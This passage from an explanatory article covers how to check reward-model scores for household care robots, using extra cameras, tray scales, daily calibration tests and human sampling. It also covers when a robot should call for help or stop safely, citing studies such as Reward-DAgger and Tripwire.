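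*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a later benchmark of robot instructions, has a similar result. Six newer models abstained in 41% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in under 3% when the instruction could mean more than one object. Neither benchmark tests reward scoring, but they suggest that a model might grade "put the cup on the tray" without reporting that there are two cups.

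### Five checks that add evidence

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 methods of checking robot behaviour and found that checks that use fewer resources, happen earlier or run more often tend to be less credible. A person's judgment is closest to what the task means, but it takes time. A model's own uncertainty takes almost no resources to obtain, but it describes the model rather than the object the robot is handling, such as a cup. A home will probably need several kinds of check. The figures in the examples below are illustrative.

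A second camera helps most when the viewpoint causes the error. Suppose that, with one camera, a model scores 10% of failed attempts as successes, 7% because of the camera's angle and 3% because the model misses that the cup is the wrong colour. A second camera has the same error rates, and its angle errors are independent of the first camera's. About 3.5% of failures are then scored as successes from both cameras. This includes the 3% with the wrong cup, which scores highly from either angle, and about 0.5% (7% × 7%) where both angles cause errors. Multiplying 10% by 10% would give only 1%, because it treats the colour errors as independent too. A model that reads both views jointly, as AnyviewMeter does, may be more accurate than two separate scores, but it can still miss the wrong colour.

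A robot can also get a second view by moving its own camera. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord may be caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. They recommend that the robot look from another viewpoint or ask the user, and treat the cord's position as unknown rather than safe until then.

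A scale in the tray measures weight, which no camera does. If the reading rises by 310 grams and stays there, something about as heavy as a full cup is on the tray, whatever the lighting. If the cup is behind the tray or on the floor, the reading doesn't rise. The scale can't show whether the robot delivered the right cup, because the amount of tea varies more than the weight of the cups, and a resident's hand resting on the tray can distort the reading. A contact sensor in the gripper can detect a lost grip, but after a normal release it shows only that the robot has let go, not where the cup ended up.

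Software can check a score without extra equipment by brightening the picture slightly or trimming its edges, then scoring it again. If the original scores 0.85 and the brighter copy 0.50, the score depends too much on the light. An engineer can use a conformal threshold to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. But if every copy with the green cup scores 0.70, the check passes even though the score is wrong. The edits test the model without adding information about the scene, so they can't reveal a hidden tray. They must also leave the correct score unchanged, which rules out mirroring the picture for a task such as "put the cup on the left".

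A daily test uses a scene whose true state is known. Each morning, a carer puts the cup on the tray, then behind it, then on its side, and the software compares the three scores with those from the day of installation. The two wrong placements expose a model that gives everything a high score. The test can catch a bumped camera, a dirty lens or a new lamp, but a problem that starts later in the day goes undetected until the next test. If the robot does 200 tasks a day and a cleaner knocks the camera at a random time, the robot will do an average of 100 tasks before that test.

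People can notice the green cup, but only in the attempts they check. If a share r of accepted attempts is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 3% of scores are wrong, a carer has to check 99 attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten checks a day, this takes ten days. The sample should include attempts that caused no alarm, because reviewing only the alarms would leave missed errors undetected. People can disagree about borderline cases, such as a cup close to the edge of the tray.

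The table gives rough costs for one robot.

| Check | Effect on privacy | Carers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera | films more of the room, perhaps including the bed | little, unless someone moves it |
| Scale in the tray | no images, but its log shows when a resident drinks | cleaning, charging and resetting |
| Edited copies of the image | no new recording if the robot processes them itself | none, apart from answering alarms |
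| Daily test of three placements | small if the room is empty | 1 minute a day, or 6 hours a year |
| Ten outcomes judged by a person | large if someone reviews video, smaller if a carer looks at the tray | over 3 minutes a day, or 20 hours a year |

Together, the last two checks take over four minutes per robot each day. In a facility with ten robots, carers spend about 43 minutes a day on them, not including time spent responding to alarms.

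### Calling a person when progress stops

A robot can use its reward model to decide when to ask for help. In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), a person takes over when Robometer's progress score drops or stops rising. The person finishes the attempt, and the policy learns from their actions instead of from the score. A wrong score can waste the person's time or miss a failure, but it doesn't directly reward the wrong behaviour.

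The rule examines the last 75 and the last 225 steps. For each window, it calculates Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the scores and time, which is 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. The robot asks for help if

(ρ₇₅ < −0.9 and Δ ≥ 0.05) or ρ₂₂₅ < 0,

where Δ is how far the score has fallen from its highest value in the short window. The first condition detects a sudden loss of progress, such as a dropped cup. The second detects a robot that is stuck, for example because it keeps missing the handle. The minimum drop is necessary because ρ ignores size. A steady fall from 0.503 to 0.500 gives −1, just like a fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

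A lamp that adds 0.2 to every score has no effect on this rule, but a lamp that goes off during the task can cause a false alarm. Suppose progress is rising slowly and the change in light pushes every later score below all the earlier ones in the window. If k of the n scores come after the change, then

ρ = 1 − 6k(n − k)/(n² − 1).

For n = 225, ρ becomes negative at k = 48, so the robot calls someone 48 steps after the lamp goes off. The short window doesn't trigger a call because its ρ never falls below −0.5 in this case. The green cup is a harder problem because neither condition triggers if the score rises steadily as the robot carries the cup to the tray.

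Li and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the rule flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag. At its best settings, the rule reached at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks, higher than the five alternatives they tested. They then used one group of settings from simulation unchanged on a real robot arm. The table shows the policy's success rate without help, before and after two rounds of human corrections. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky, and Diff-DAgger uses the policy's own uncertainty to decide when to request it.

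| Real task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Marker into a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance. The policy improved on all four tasks only with Reward-DAgger. Three of the tasks matched or closely resembled examples in Robometer's training data, which may have helped.

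The rule responds only after something has gone wrong, and a robot may keep missing a grasp for several seconds before it does. Li and colleagues say this limits its use in high-risk settings. The delay may be acceptable with a marker and a cup, but not when the robot is moving towards someone's face.

### Stopping when a person interferes

*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster check for people who get in the robot's way. An agent, a large general model that plans the task, starts the robot's policy and writes a short program, the tripwire, to run alongside it. The program can use a small VLM to locate a person, calculate the distance from a depth image, and store earlier measurements. When it detects a problem, the robot stops and holds still before the agent works out what to do next. The robot also stops if the program crashes or takes too long.

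On a real robot, a check took 0.24 seconds on average, while a decision by the agent took 4.3 seconds. A hand moving at one metre per second would travel 24 centimetres during the check and 4.3 metres during the decision.

The main test had 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which an animated person blocked the robot's route, moved objects, changed something such as a refrigerator door, or worked nearby. Any contact with the person counted as failure. The strongest policy succeeded in 61.9% of scenes without the person but only 20.8% with them. The table shows the results when the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, supervised this policy in different ways. The last column covers the 150 scenes that at least one of the main methods could solve without the person.

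| Method | Success with the person | Episodes without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks only between actions | 31.0% | 61.3% |
| Agent writes and updates tripwires | 38.7% | 81.3% |
| Agent writes one tripwire and keeps it | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| Robot holds still if the person is within 0.6 m | 16.1% | 86.0% |

The fixed distance rule was the safest but completed the fewest tasks. It would work especially badly in care settings, where the resident is often within 60 centimetres of the tray. Updating the tripwire helps because once the agent has decided that a seated person is not in the way, the program only needs to detect whether that person comes closer or reaches out.

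The simulator paused while the models were computing, so its results don't include computing delays. In the real tests, which had no such pauses, a researcher blocked the arm or moved the target object while the robot was hanging up a mug or a towel. The robot succeeded in 25 of 40 trials with tripwires, 5 of 40 with the agent alone and 1 of 40 with the policy alone.

A tripwire's signal could mark the moments when a carer blocks the view or does part of the task, so that the training software leaves out the reward model's scores for those moments. The tripwire doesn't check whether a score is correct.

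### Responding to an alarm

Holding still is often right for an arm that is fixed to a table and has an empty gripper, but it can cause harm in other situations. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride, and that cutting the power may release a load. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that humanoids need working balance control to stay upright, so even standing still depends on software.

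A robot can also spill what it is carrying if it stops too abruptly. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop requires an earlier warning because the arm keeps moving for longer.

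During physical care, a resident may depend on the robot's next movement. If a robot lets go of a woman's forearm while helping her up from a chair, she may fall, and if it freezes, she has to balance with her knees half bent. It should usually keep supporting her and help her back into the chair. A robot that is feeding her may need to pull back instead, because a spoon left in her mouth could keep her from turning away or coughing. It should withdraw the spoon slowly.

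*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies an idea from car safety, the minimum risk condition. A faulty car should pull over rather than switch off. Engineers would have to define such a condition for each stage of a care robot's task before anyone relies on the robot for support.

If the first response doesn't solve the problem, the robot needs others to fall back on. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) has the robot first stop safely, then return to an earlier safe position, then make a new plan and finally request a human operator. The paper also requires counting how often the robot uses each step, because a robot that constantly stops may be safe but isn't useful. In physical care, the first step would often have to be continued support or a slow withdrawal rather than a stop.

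A robot that needs help should ask a busy carer a question that is easy to answer, such as "Is the blue cup on the tray?", rather than report an unusual score. If a carer needs three minutes to arrive, the robot must be able to wait safely for that long. When a handover to a person fails, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) calls for the robot to remain in a safe state and alert the operator.

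The software should treat a discarded score as missing, not as zero. If progress was 0.6 when a carer's back hid the tray, recording a zero would wrongly penalise the robot by 0.6. But missing scores can distort the success rate. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts succeed, and alarms remove the scores of 6 successes and 20 failures. The success rate would then appear to be 54 out of 74, or 73%, instead of 60%. A better report would list 54 successes, 20 failures and 26 unknown outcomes.

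Suspending learning means pausing updates to the policy, the reward model and the alarm threshold. If a daily test fails, the software should also set aside every recording made since the last test that passed, because the fault could have begun at any point after that test. The robot may still be able to do simple tasks while learning is paused if a person checks the results.

### One alarm from start to finish

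In this invented case, a robot is lowering a full cup of tea towards a resident's tray when a carer reaches across to straighten a blanket. About a quarter of a second later, a visual check detects her arm and raises an alarm. The cup is still five centimetres above the tray, so letting go would spill the tea, and a sudden stop could throw it towards the resident. The robot slows smoothly, lifts the cup and moves it back over the table, away from both people. The software marks the scores as missing from the moment of the alarm and suspends learning.

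The carer steps back after 12 seconds. The robot waits until it has detected nobody in its workspace for two seconds, the delay used in one of Chen and colleagues' real trials. The carer has moved the tray 15 centimetres and put a glass on it, so the old plan no longer works. The robot moves its head camera to view the whole tray, finds a free space and sets down the cup.

The reward model gives the image of the result a score of 0.91 and a slightly brighter copy 0.89. The scale shows 310 grams more than before the robot put down the cup. The wrong cup could also pass all these checks, so the robot asks the resident whether this is the one she wanted. She says yes, and the robot moves on to its next task.

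Learning stays suspended because the carer may have bumped the camera. When the tray is free, she puts an empty cup on it, then behind it, then on its side. The three scores are close to those from installation day, so the software resumes learning. If the scores had changed, an engineer would first have had to correct the camera or recalibrate the model. The software uses the recording from the point where the robot continued the task and leaves out the part where the carer moved the tray.
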